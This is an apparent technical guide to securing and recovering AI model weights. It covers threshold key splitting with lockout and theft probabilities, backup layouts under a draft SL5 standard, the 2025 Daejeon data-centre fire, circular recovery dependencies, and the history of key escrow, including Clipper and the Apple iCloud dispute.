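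Moving to two-of-three gave up the association's original aim of preventing any two trustees from decrypting votes without the third. Readers raised this objection in the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), and one suggested three-of-five instead. That would work, but three-of-four would have been enough to stop two trustees from colluding and to survive the loss of one key. In general, stopping *c* people from colluding requires a threshold of *c* + 1, and surviving *m* losses as well requires *c* + 1 + *m* members.

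### What research on election trustees recommends

Benaloh and colleagues describe two simple ways to make the all-trustee design less fragile. Trustees can work in pairs, with each partner keeping a copy of the pair's key. Or three trustees can sit around a table and each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, so any two of them can decrypt together but none can alone. The result is a two-of-three scheme that needs no new cryptography.

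They also want trustees to understand their role, bring devices and software from sources they trust, and inspect what they are asked to decrypt. In the deployments they review, trustees mostly press the buttons they are told to, on equipment the organiser supplies. An organiser who can replace every trustee's software can steal every share, whatever the threshold.

Their most useful warning is that the organiser and the technology supplier have a strong incentive to keep secret copies of all the keys. If a volunteer loses a key and the count fails, the public will probably blame them more than the volunteer. A security manager at an AI laboratory has the same incentive when the rules require every share. Spare shares that everyone knows about are much safer than an unofficial copy of the whole key.

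### The odds of lockout and theft

Suppose each holder independently has a probability *p* of losing a share in a given year and a probability *q* of having it compromised, whether by theft, bribery or deception. The owner is locked out if fewer than *t* shares survive:

P(lockout) = Σ<sub>*k* = 0 to *t* − 1</sub> C(*n*, *k*) (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> *p*<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

An attacker gets the key if at least *t* shares are compromised:

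P(theft) = Σ<sub>*k* = *t* to *n*</sub> C(*n*, *k*) *q*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *q*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders from *n*. In a two-of-three scheme with *p* = 5%, lockout occurs if holders lose exactly two shares (probability 3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95) or all three (0.05<sup>3</sup>), for a total probability of 0.73%.

The table uses a 5% chance of loss and a 2% chance of compromise per holder. These inputs are illustrative, and a laboratory should replace them with its own estimates.

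| Scheme | Lockout | Theft | Lost shares that cause lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 2% | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% | 2 |
| 3-of-4 | 1.4% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 3 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.0005% | 4 |

Splitting a key among three people and requiring every share makes lockout nearly three times as likely as it is with an unsplit key, because losing any one share is enough to cause it. But splitting the key this way makes theft 2,500 times less likely.

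Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse theft would be than lockout. Moving from 3-of-5 to 3-of-3 raises the chance of lockout by about 14.1 percentage points and lowers the chance of theft by about 0.007 points, so 3-of-3 is better only if theft would be at least about 2,000 times as bad as lockout. Compared with 2-of-3, it is better if theft would be at least about 115 times as bad. The cryptographers' original choice of 3-of-3 was therefore easier to justify over 2-of-3, which replaced it, than over 3-of-5.

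The 4-of-7 scheme has lower odds of both theft and lockout than 3-of-3 if the owner can find seven holders as reliable as the original three. It is then the better choice at any ratio, including the ratio of 2,000 that some models may be dangerous enough to justify. Groups of this size are practical, as the internet's root key has seven holders of recovery shares. It is harder to find seven people who are equally careful and whose failures are unrelated.

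### When shares fail together

Shares, like copies, are rarely as independent as the formulas assume. The holders may use the same model of smart card, keep their shares in the same building or follow the same faulty instructions.

Suppose a single event, such as a fire or a firmware bug, has a 1% chance each year of destroying every share. The chance of lockout is then 1% plus 99% of the figure in the table. For 3-of-5 it rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and for 4-of-7 from 0.02% to about 1.0%. No choice of *n* and *t* brings it below 1%. Halving the chance of the shared event would reduce the 3-of-5 figure to about 0.6%, a much bigger improvement than adding two holders to make it 4-of-7.

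The chance of theft also can't fall below the chance that a single failure leaks every share. If all the holders run the same software and it has a 0.1% chance of leaking every share, the chance of theft under 3-of-5 rises roughly fourteenfold, from 0.008% to about 0.11%.

Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, where officials used a threshold scheme and voters cast 113 ballots. The trustees were ordinary citizens whose devices required their fingerprints. But the election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives containing exported copies of the keys. The drives protected against a broken device, but not against a fire or a dishonest administrator. This may have been a sensible compromise for a small county election, but it would protect model weights little better than a single key in a safe.

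Swiss Post, which runs Switzerland's internet voting system, separates its shares more carefully. It holds four keys on four machines that run Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Windows, so that a flaw in one operating system does not expose all of them. However, the first three are versions of Linux and have much of their code in common. The variety also helps only against theft. The system is a variation on the design that needs every key, so a fault that destroyed any one key could still block the count unless there was a backup.

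A designer can limit shared failures by counting how many shares depend on each building, device model, software supplier and employer. If more than *n* − *t* shares depend on one of them, its failure locks out the owner. If *t* or more do, compromising it exposes the key. With 3-of-5, both rules allow at most two shares to depend on any one of them, so the owner needs at least three buildings and three device models. With 3-of-3, the first rule allows none, which no arrangement can meet.

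### One holder's power to block

A share that its holder refuses to use has the same effect as a lost one. In a 3-of-3 scheme, any one holder can block use of the key, while in a 3-of-5 scheme, blocking it takes three. The number of holders needed to block use of the key can matter as much as the number needed to use it, especially if holders might refuse during a dispute or die without passing on their share.

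Sometimes a laboratory wants to give someone a veto, as the draft SL5 standard does for custodians over operations on model weights. If the laboratory enforces the veto by splitting a secret between a custodian and an engineer, this 2-of-2 scheme has a 9.75% chance of lockout under the same illustrative odds.

A better arrangement uses the pairing method from electronic voting. Two custodians each keep a copy of the first half of the key, and two engineers each keep a copy of the second. One custodian and one engineer can still use the key together, but neither group can use it alone. The chance of lockout falls to about 0.5%, because both people in a pair would have to lose their copies. The chance of theft rises from 0.04% to 0.16%. Each group can block use of the key, but one person's absence or carelessness cannot cause a permanent loss of access.

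### Checking that shares are valid

Plain Shamir sharing does not detect a bad share. If holder 2 in the first example writes down 3 instead of 2, the first two holders would calculate 20 − 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11, and get the wrong secret without any warning. If a third share is available, they can see that the points do not lie on one line, but not which point is wrong. They would have to try each pair of shares on the encrypted file until one opened it.

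Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check a share as soon as it arrives. The owner publishes the secret and the slope in disguised form, as powers of 2 modulo 23. In the example, these are 2<sup>7</sup> = 13 and 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. Holder 2 calculates 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 from the share and 13 × 8<sup>2</sup> = 4 from the published numbers. The results match, so the share is good. The miscopied share would give 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 and fail the check.

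Anyone could work backwards from 13 to 7 because these numbers are small, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

Holders can repeat the check whenever they like without meeting or revealing anything. A trustee who had to repeat it halfway through an election would discover a lost key before the count. But the check proves only that the holder has the right number, not that the software for combining shares still runs or that anyone remembers how to use it.

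### Refreshing shares when holders change

When a holder leaves, the others need to make the old share useless and create a new one. They can do this without changing the secret by adding shares of zero. For example, the line *g*(*x*) = 5*x* has a height of 0 at *x* = 0, and its heights at the three points are 5, 10 and 4 modulo 11. Adding these to the old shares of 10, 2 and 5 gives new shares of 4, 1 and 9, which lie on the line 7 + 8*x*, so the secret is still 7. Combining holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gives 20 − 1 = 19, or 8 modulo 11, instead of 7.

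In practice, each holder contributes a random set of shares of zero, so nobody knows the overall change. Benaloh and colleagues describe this as part of a proposal to replace human election trustees with sealed areas of processors, on machines from different manufacturers. To remove a device, the others refresh their shares without it. That leaves *n* − 1 shares and the same threshold, so the group can survive one fewer loss. A separate procedure adds a new device to restore the margin. If an operator keeps removing devices without replacing them, the group eventually has fewer than *t* members and can do nothing.

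Human groups can gradually lose shares in the same way. A 3-of-5 group that has lost two shares still works, which makes the problem easy to ignore, but losing a third makes the key permanently inaccessible. The remaining three holders can create replacement shares only while all three are still available, so the owner should act after the first loss.

Regular refreshing also stops small risks from building up. With the same illustrative odds, if a 3-of-5 group goes ten years without checking or replacing anything, each holder has a 40% chance of having lost a share, and the chance of lockout is about 32%. If the group finds and replaces lost shares every year, the ten-year chance of lockout is about 1.2%. The ten-year chance of key theft is 4.6% without refreshing and 0.08% with it, because refreshing prevents an attacker from combining a share stolen one year with two stolen later.

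Refreshing does not cancel a complete set of old shares, so three former holders who kept theirs can still rebuild the key. If the owner can't be confident that fewer than *t* old shares survive, the owner needs to create a new key and destroy every copy of the data key that the old one can open. Refreshing also makes the owner's backups of the old shares useless. If holders erase their old shares before anyone has checked the new ones, a failed refresh can lock out the entire group.

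## Keeping backup copies without making theft easier

Key holders who still have every share can't recover the weights if the encrypted file is lost, so that file needs its own backups. How many copies of the file to keep is a separate decision from how many copies of the key to keep.

### Copies of the file and copies of the key

A sensible planning rule is to assume that a thief already has the encrypted file. Extra copies of the file then don't add to the risk of theft, so a laboratory can keep many of them. It should keep few copies of the key, because each one still adds to the risk.

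A thief who copies an encrypted file can open it if the key leaks ten years later, even if the laboratory has since re-encrypted its own copies under a new key. If the data key is stored beside the file and protected by an older public-key method such as ElGamal, the thief can also keep both and wait for a large quantum computer, which could break that method. Such a computer probably could not break a 256-bit symmetric cipher. A laboratory that spreads its copies widely should therefore protect the data key with a symmetric or quantum-resistant method.

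A more common mistake is to back up an encrypted file and its key together. Many backup programs copy everything on a server, including any configuration file that contains a key. Anyone who steals that backup can decrypt the file.

### A layout for one model

For the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, a laboratory could proceed as follows:

1. Put everything needed to run the model into one package. Besides the weights, this means the architecture, the code, the tokenizer (which turns text into the numbers the model works on), the exact versions of libraries and drivers, and some test prompts with the answers the model gave.
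2. Encrypt the package in pieces of about a gigabyte, so that one damaged bit spoils one piece instead of the whole file.
3. Calculate a hash of each encrypted piece. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes.
4. Keep the original at the main data centre, a second copy on disconnected disks at another site, and a third on tape, which can share the second site.
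5. Store the encrypted data key with every copy.
6. Spread the shares of the key-encryption key over three other buildings.
7. Keep the decryption program and the instructions outside the encrypted package.

The fourth step follows the 3-2-1 rule, which TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* recommends: three copies, on two kinds of storage, with one off site.

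One copy has to be disconnected because a live mirror also copies mistakes. If the engineer in Beijing who deleted 89 terabytes had been working on mirrored servers, the mirror would have deleted the data too. In the government report *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스·혁신 추진방향*, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026) distinguishes backup (copying and keeping data) from disaster recovery (getting a service running again quickly), and says that an organisation with a disaster-recovery system still needs backups and off-site storage.

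Hashes matter because disks decay unnoticed. Manufacturers commonly rate hard disks at up to one unreadable error per 10<sup>14</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Two terabytes is 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, so reading the whole file once has up to a 15% chance of hitting an error on the cheaper disks and up to 1.6% on the better ones. The 2,000 hashes take up only 64 kilobytes, and staff at the storage site can check them without being able to decrypt anything. If both sites have damage, it is probably in different pieces, so staff can assemble one good copy from the two.

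An attacker who can alter the file can also alter a list of hashes stored beside it, so the laboratory should sign the list or keep another copy of it with the key shares. Matching hashes show only that the file has not changed, so the laboratory should also rehearse decrypting it to check that someone still can.

Separating the sites greatly reduces the chance of permanent loss. Suppose each building has an independent 1% chance of burning down in a given year. With everything in one building, the chance of losing the model is 1%. With the file in two buildings, the chance of losing both copies is 0.01%. If a 3-of-5 key has two shares in one building, two in another and one in a third, losing any two of those buildings causes a lockout, which has a 0.03% chance. The total chance of losing access is about 0.04%, or 25 times lower than with everything in one building.

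### When the weights may not leave by network

The draft SL5 standard makes it harder to get a copy of the weights to a second site. Thiergart and colleagues put every system that handles a protected model's weights inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated network in a single facility. A laboratory may have several enclaves in different places, but it may not connect them directly by network. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that even if every other defence failed, a thief would need an impractically long time to get the weights out.

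The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists the threshold among its open questions, so the caps in this table are hypothetical. At one megabit per second, for example, transferring 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits would take 16 million seconds, or 185 days.

| Outbound rate | 2-terabyte file | Compressed copy, 0.5 terabytes | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (no cap) | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under a microsecond |
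| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 milliseconds |

The cap blocks ordinary remote backups as well as theft because the hardware only counts bits. It cannot distinguish a backup from a stolen copy, especially as both would be encrypted. If backup traffic were exempt, a thief could use the exemption to send out a stolen copy quickly. Sending the backup slowly is not much better, since at one megabit per second it would use the whole allowance for six months and leave no room for the model's answers.

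The cap restricts the owner more than a thief, because a backup needs to be exact and a thief may accept a compressed copy. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the transfer to a quarter, though it usually reduces quality somewhat.

For anything larger than the cap allows, the draft requires encrypted physical media with appropriate safeguards, which means carrying drives between sites. Staff should read each drive back and compare its hashes before it leaves and again when it arrives. The source copy should stay where it is until the second check succeeds.

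The last column of the table shows the danger in this: no practical cap delays the theft of a key. As long as the weights exist only inside the enclave, a thief has to get terabytes past the cap, but a thief who has stolen a backup drive needs only the 32-byte key. Assuming that the thief already has the file is therefore less harmless here than elsewhere, because keeping a backup removes a layer of protection.

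A laboratory can recover much of that protection by making sure the enclave cannot read its own backups. The software in the enclave generates a new data key for each drive, encrypts that key with a public recovery key, and erases the unencrypted copy once the drive is written and checked. The matching private key exists only as shares held elsewhere, so someone who later breaks into the enclave will not find a usable key to the drive there. The public-key method should be quantum-resistant.

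Finished weights never change, so one successful delivery per model is enough until the drives age. While a model is training, nearly all its weights change between one saved checkpoint and the next, so sending only the changes saves little. In a fire, the laboratory would lose all the training done since the last drive left. Daily deliveries might be feasible. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that enclaves training a model together could exchange updates on physical media once a day.

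A laboratory that already runs the same model in two enclaves has a second copy without extra exposure. It should still keep a disconnected copy, because one faulty update could wipe both enclaves.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government learned the danger of not having a second site when a fire broke out at its data centre in Daejeon on the evening of 26 September 2025. The National Information Resources Service runs the centre, where many ministries keep their systems. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement, to separate them from the servers, when one caught fire. All 709 systems in the centre stopped, according to the National AI Strategy Committee.

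TechRadar reported that the fire directly took down 96 systems, 95 of which had backups. The exception was G-Drive, an internal cloud store for civil servants' work documents. The government judged its 858 terabytes of data irrecoverable, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. The newspaper also reported that about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there.

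Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* put the loss at about eight years of data and noted that the government had told staff to store files on G-Drive instead of their office computers. Centralising the files removed the copies on those computers that would have survived the fire.

The files were lost because the storage burned, not because anyone lost a key, and no key could have brought them back. The fire is evidence about where to keep copies, but not about how reliable key holders are.

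The official reason for having no outside backup was that G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". Low performance would explain a slow backup better than the lack of one. Copying 858 terabytes over a one-gigabit line would take about 79 days, and later backups would need to copy only the changes. Archival cloud storage would cost less than $900 a month. These figures leave out staff, software and the strain on a slow system, but they make it hard to accept that a backup was impossible. An AI laboratory may well keep its old models and training checkpoints on the same kind of cheap, large and slow storage, and its managers will be tempted to give the same reason for not backing them up.

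Staff had restored 693 systems in Daejeon by 14 November and the remaining 16, which they moved to another centre in Daegu, by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. Restoring G-Drive as a service did not restore its contents. Officials said that formally approved documents also existed in a separate document system, but the files that people had saved only on G-Drive had no second copy. Almost a year later, Financial News' *BAI* (2026), reporting on an inquiry by the state auditor, still listed lost work data among the damage.

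Recovery was slow even with backups. An official of the data centre told the committee's task force that many systems had no disaster-recovery arrangements, so staff had to restore backups by hand and bring in new equipment. The auditor found that the centre had set no target times for recovery and had started with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Financial News reported that 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to recover. A laboratory with a perfect copy of its weights could face a similar delay if it had no suitable chips to run them on.

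Security rules also interfered with fire safety. Five months before the fire, the National Fire Agency had decided to inspect the centre, but an official there refused because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). SL5 facilities would be far more restricted, but the draft lets people without clearance enter under continuous escort. A laboratory should make sure in advance that fire inspectors can enter this way.

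The government now plans to make its most important systems recoverable within an hour, as 최 (2026) reported in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*. It aims to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028 and to close the Daejeon centre in 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검* (2026).

Fast recovery costs much more than slow recovery. The committee's plan for 2026 budgets 212 billion won, about 16.3 billion per system, to run 13 systems at two sites simultaneously. It budgets another 94 billion won, about 0.8 billion per system, to replicate the data of 121 others so that staff can rebuild them on different servers. Restoring retired weights can wait for weeks, so replicating the data is enough for them. A service that renews chip licences may need to run at two sites.

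### Recovery that needs the system that is down

A circular dependency exists when people need a system to repair that same system. One example is the password manager that held the combination to its own safe. Daejeon may have had a small circular dependency too. 김 (2026) reported in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* that a manual was on a PC, so people may have been unable to read it when the computers were off and they needed it.

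Disk encryption produced a much larger example on 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and many of them crashed again each time they restarted. To repair a machine, a technician only had to start it in a recovery mode and delete one file. But if the disk was protected by BitLocker, Windows' built-in disk encryption, the technician often had to enter a 48-digit recovery key first.

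Organisations had stored those keys centrally, as good practice recommends, but some had put them on Windows servers that ran the same CrowdStrike software and had also crashed. If a server's own disk also needed a recovery key, the keys were stuck on a disk that staff couldn't unlock. Staff then had to restore the server from an older backup or find a copy of its key elsewhere before they could start on the laptops. An organisation with neither would have permanently lost any data that existed only on the locked disks.

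Facebook's engineers lost access to the company's data centres on 4 October 2021 without losing any keys. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command disconnected the network that links the data centres. Facebook's domain name servers, which other computers use to find Facebook, then withdrew from the internet, as they were designed to do if they lost contact with the data centres. The engineers could not connect to the data centres to undo the command, and many of the internal tools they would have used to diagnose the fault depended on the same name servers. The separate emergency network was also down.

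Facebook sent people to its data centers, where strict physical security and hardened equipment slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, wrote afterwards that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That trade is reasonable when the delay is only hours, but bad if something irreversible happens in the meantime, such as a server with the last readable copy of the weights losing power.

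Such loops could arise in many places in an SL5 facility. Thiergart and colleagues require double doors with multi-factor authentication at every entrance to the protected area. If the server that checks those credentials is inside the area and fails, the people who could fix it may be unable to get in. For links between facilities, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so the link goes down if either device does. If each is out of service 1% of the time, the link is down about 2% of the time, and a laboratory that fetches its keys over that link can't get them while it is down. The draft lists backup arrangements for these devices as an open question.

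### How to find the loops

The most direct check is to list each step of a recovery and what it needs. This table does so for a laboratory that has lost its main site and wants to restore a model elsewhere.

| Step | What it needs | A loop to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Find the instructions | A document | It is on a website behind the company login, which ran at the main site |
| Call the key holders | Their phone numbers | The only list is in the company directory |
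| Enter the vault | A working door and two authorised people | The door checks badges against a server at the main site |
| Use the recovery key | An HSM, smart cards and PINs | The HSM accepts commands only from a server whose disk key is inside that HSM |
| Start the model | Signed software and valid certificates | A certificate has expired, and the service that renews it needs the HSM |

Staff should follow each chain until it reaches something that works with every computer switched off, such as a printed page or a mechanical lock. If the chain returns to an earlier item, it is a loop. A chain that ends with "ask the security team" is unfinished until someone finds out what that team would need.

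A second check is to number the systems in the order staff would start them if everything were off. A system gets a number only when everything it needs already has one. Any system left without a number is in a dependency loop or depends on a system in one. A short program can do this for thousands of systems, but it will miss any dependency nobody wrote down, and people tend to leave out things like door badges and phone lists.

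It also helps to imagine losing one shared dependency at a time and check which recovery steps would still work. The list should include buildings, the company's login service and, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, any software that runs on every machine.

The usual way to break a dependency loop is to keep one small item outside it, such as a printed phone list, a mechanical key to the vault, or a sealed copy of the disk key for the server that controls the HSM. Copies of the phone list can go in several drawers. The copy of the disk key is a new target for theft, so it needs the same protection as the other keys, with a seal and a log so that nobody can use it unnoticed. It must also be stored where people can reach it without the server it unlocks.

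## Giving a recovery key to an outside party

Some failures can affect every copy a laboratory keeps, even if the copies are in different buildings. One administrator may have authority over all the copies, or an intruder may take over the whole laboratory. A key held by an outside party can survive such a failure, but the outside party can also steal the key, refuse to return it or give it to somebody else.

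Giving a recovery key to an outside party is called key escrow. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) used "escrow" in its dictionary sense, in which a third party hands over what it holds only when a condition is met. A laboratory that escrows its own key can set that condition itself. Most of what people know about escrow comes from the argument that followed the US government's attempt in the 1990s to set the condition for other people's keys.

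### How the Clipper chip worked

In April 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant encryption chip for telephones and similar devices. Its cipher, Skipjack, was a secret design by the National Security Agency (NSA) with 80-bit keys. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government would be able to decrypt any Clipper call it had legal authority to tap.

Denning and Smid described the system in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Smid managed the programme, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. Each chip had its own device key, which a computer split into two components when technicians programmed the chip. The computer used an operation called exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the device key were 1011 and the random first component 0110, the second would be 1101. Applying exclusive-or to the two components gives back 1011,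 but either one alone reveals nothing about the key.

NIST held one component and the Treasury Department held the other. Losing either would have made recovery impossible, so each agency kept four copies of its component on floppy disks, two in its main store and two in a backup store. Opening any of the safes required two people.

At the start of each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It had three parts:

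| Part | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the device key | 80 bits | Decrypts this one call |
| Device number | 32 bits | Identifies the device key that investigators need |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip check the field |

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips shared. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it got a field that passed the check.

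To listen to a call, investigators would:

1. Intercept it and feed it to a special computer, which used the family key to open the field and read the device number.
2. Send the number to both agencies, with a certificate of their legal authority. A government attorney also had to confirm that the wiretap was authorised.
3. Wait for two officers from each agency to bring its component by hand and load it into the computer.
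4. Let the computer combine the components into the device key, use that to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.
5. Erase the device key by the time their authority to listen ran out, and send both agencies confirmation.

Denning and Smid reported that the agencies had not yet released any components for real use. They listed many safeguards but did not assess how well those would work.

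### How Blaze got round it

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government a usable key. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) explains that the receiving chip did not know the sender's device key, so it could not tell whether the field contained the real session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum.

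A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit block has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A cheating user could generate random blocks and test them on their own device until one passed. Blaze tried this on a prototype card the NSA had supplied. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so finding a passing block would take about 42 minutes on average, or under 45 seconds with 60 cards working in parallel. The receiving device would accept the block and decrypt the message as usual. Investigators who opened the block would find a random device number and a random string where the session key should have been.

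Two people who were both willing to cheat did not need to search for a valid field. In most encryption modes, the receiver's device could generate one and feed it back to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one.

The government replied in June 1994 to a draft of the paper that put the search at 28 minutes. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly pointed out that the attack did not help anyone eavesdrop on users and was too slow for telephone calls. It said criminals would find it simpler to use a device without escrow or add a second layer of encryption. It also said government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature and had accepted this. The reply is a fair defence of the telephone product but a weaker one for email and stored files, where a wait of 42 minutes may not matter. In it, the government also concedes that escrow would work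 mainly against people who made no effort to avoid it.

Denning and Smid wrote that production cards would count bad fields and could pause or lock up after too many. Blaze had warned that such a limit would let an attacker lock an honest user's device by adding noise to the line. He preferred a longer checksum, because with 32 bits the same search would take one card about five years.

A laboratory has no reason to cheat its own recovery system, but it can do the same damage by accidentally depositing the wrong 32 bytes. The custodian cannot tell them from the right ones, and it may be years before anyone notices. A checksum on the deposit shows only that the bytes arrived intact.

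A better check is to have the custodian use the key. If the custodian holds a private recovery key, the laboratory can encrypt a random number with the matching public key and ask the custodian to decrypt and return it. The laboratory also needs to check that the data key stored beside the weights was encrypted with the same public key.

### The case against government escrow

Clipper never caught on. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) wrote that AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, a telephone device that sold for over $1,000. He thought the scheme would have failed even without the flaw he found, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming nearly free, and because the growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target.

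The government proposed other forms of escrow, some with private companies holding the keys. Abelson, Anderson and nine other cryptographers and security experts examined key escrow in general in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997, revised 1998). They argued that most of the risk came from what governments were asking for, so better engineering could not remove it.

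Any escrow system creates a second way to get at the data. The people who run it can abuse their access for money or ideology, or because someone is blackmailing them. A custodian that serves many customers also gathers their most valuable keys in one place, which makes an expensive attack worthwhile. Splitting each key between two custodians reduces this risk but at least doubles the cost of holding it.

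Government requirements made these problems worse. US rules required custodians to answer requests within two hours at any time of day, which left little time to check whether a request was genuine. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might send requests. The owner was not supposed to find out about a release, so the person most likely to notice a mistaken or fraudulent one could not object.

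Abelson and colleagues accepted that a business might want a way to recover its own encrypted archive, and suggested that a bank safe deposit box might be the best place for the backup key. A business has little use for recovering the key to a phone call, because the callers can agree on a new one if it fails. It also seldom needs a key within two hours, and has no need for recovery to happen without its knowledge. They concluded that a recovery system built for owners and one built for covert surveillance would have almost nothing in common.

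### Which objections apply to a laboratory

Escrowing the key to retired model weights is close to the use of key escrow that Abelson and colleagues accepted, because the weights are stored data, the laboratory chooses to take part, and it can usually wait days or weeks to get them back. Several of the objections that Abelson and colleagues raised still apply.

| Objection | Does it apply to a laboratory's voluntary escrow? |
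|---|---|
| The owner does not know about a release | No, if the agreement requires notice. A secret legal order could override it |
| Fast access leaves no time for checks | No for retired weights. Yes for a service that must be back within hours |
| The system is too large to run securely | No. It involves a few keys and people who can meet |
| Old communications become readable | No. The weights are stored data, which must stay readable anyway |
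| Insiders can abuse their access | Yes |
| The custodian becomes a target | Yes, and a single key may be worth an expensive attack |
| The custodian cannot be sure who is asking | Yes, especially if the laboratory has lost its usual credentials |
| The custodian changes over the years | Yes. It may relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor |

Identifying the person who asks for the key is harder than it may seem. Abelson and colleagues noted that a supervisor in a small office can recognise a colleague, but a distant custodian has to rely on documents, which people can forge, or digital signatures, whose keys people can steal. A laboratory that needs escrow has probably just suffered a serious failure, in which it may also have lost its signing keys. A custodian that accepts only signed requests might then have to turn away the rightful owner.

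Abelson and colleagues also wrote that nobody ever needs to recover a lost signing key, which is a good reason to keep most signing keys out of escrow. The exception is again the key to chips with a single fixed trust anchor. A custodian with that whole key could issue valid commands to the chips, so the laboratory should split the key into shares and give outsiders too few to sign without the laboratory.

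### *Keys Under Doormats* and the Apple dispute

The US government gave up on mandatory escrow around 2000. The idea returned in 2014 and 2015, when the head of the FBI and the British prime minister warned that encryption was preventing investigators from getting evidence. All eleven of the original authors and four others responded in Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), *Keys Under Doormats*.

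"Keys Under Doormats" repeated the earlier argument and added that the internet had made the problem harder. Modern messaging systems discard each key after use so that a later theft does not expose old messages, and an escrow requirement would undo that protection. The paper also raised the question of which governments would have access to a product sold worldwide. Its most useful objection for a laboratory is to the requirement for fast access. Engineers normally protect an extremely valuable key by keeping it offline or splitting it between several holders, and neither is practical if the police need it quickly. A laboratory that can wait for its key can do both. The paper noted that many companies already escrowed the encryption keys to their own devices, and that the difficulty was in extending this to the whole world.

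Ten years later the dispute was over data that people store with Apple. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to. Apple also cannot restore access for a user who loses those keys, so it requires anyone who turns the feature on to set up a recovery key or name a trusted contact who can help.

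The British government ordered Apple, in a technical capability notice, to keep the ability to access iCloud accounts. Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection feature for British users in February 2025. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government later narrowed its demand to users in the UK and that Apple went back to court.

For almost two years the government would not confirm that the notice existed. On 19 November 2026, three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). They rejected the argument that confirmation would damage national security, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple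 technical capability notice* (2026), it will probably do so in the first half of 2027.

The British power applies to telecommunications operators, a broad category that includes many online services but not necessarily a firm that only stores keys. The case still matters to a laboratory because a government can order a custodian to use any access it has, and may try to stop a company from giving that access up. The order may also be secret. British law forbids a company to disclose such a notice without permission, so a custodian that agreed by contract to warn the owner might be unable to do so.

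### Choosing a custodian

There appears to be no public record of how any custodian has handled the keys to a large AI model, so a laboratory has to compare custodians by what they could do with the key and what others could make them do.

| Custodian | What could it steal? | What could it withhold? | What could others compel it to give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The whole model, if it also stores the encrypted file | The key and perhaps the file, by suspending the account | Anything it can decrypt, in each country whose courts can reach it |
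| Specialist escrow firm | The key, but usually not the file | The key, for example in a dispute over fees | The key. A small firm may not be able to afford a legal fight |
| Government body | The key, and it may have other ways to get the file | The key, if policy changes | The key, on its own government's orders |
| Several institutions, each with a share | Nothing, unless enough of them collude | Nothing, unless enough of them refuse | One share from each, so an order to one is not enough |

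A cloud provider is convenient and usually has a strong security team. But some providers also develop AI models, so the laboratory may be giving its key to a competitor. A specialist firm has less conflict of interest but may be much easier to break into than the laboratory. Foreign courts have less power over a government body than over a company, but that body's government might want the model for itself.

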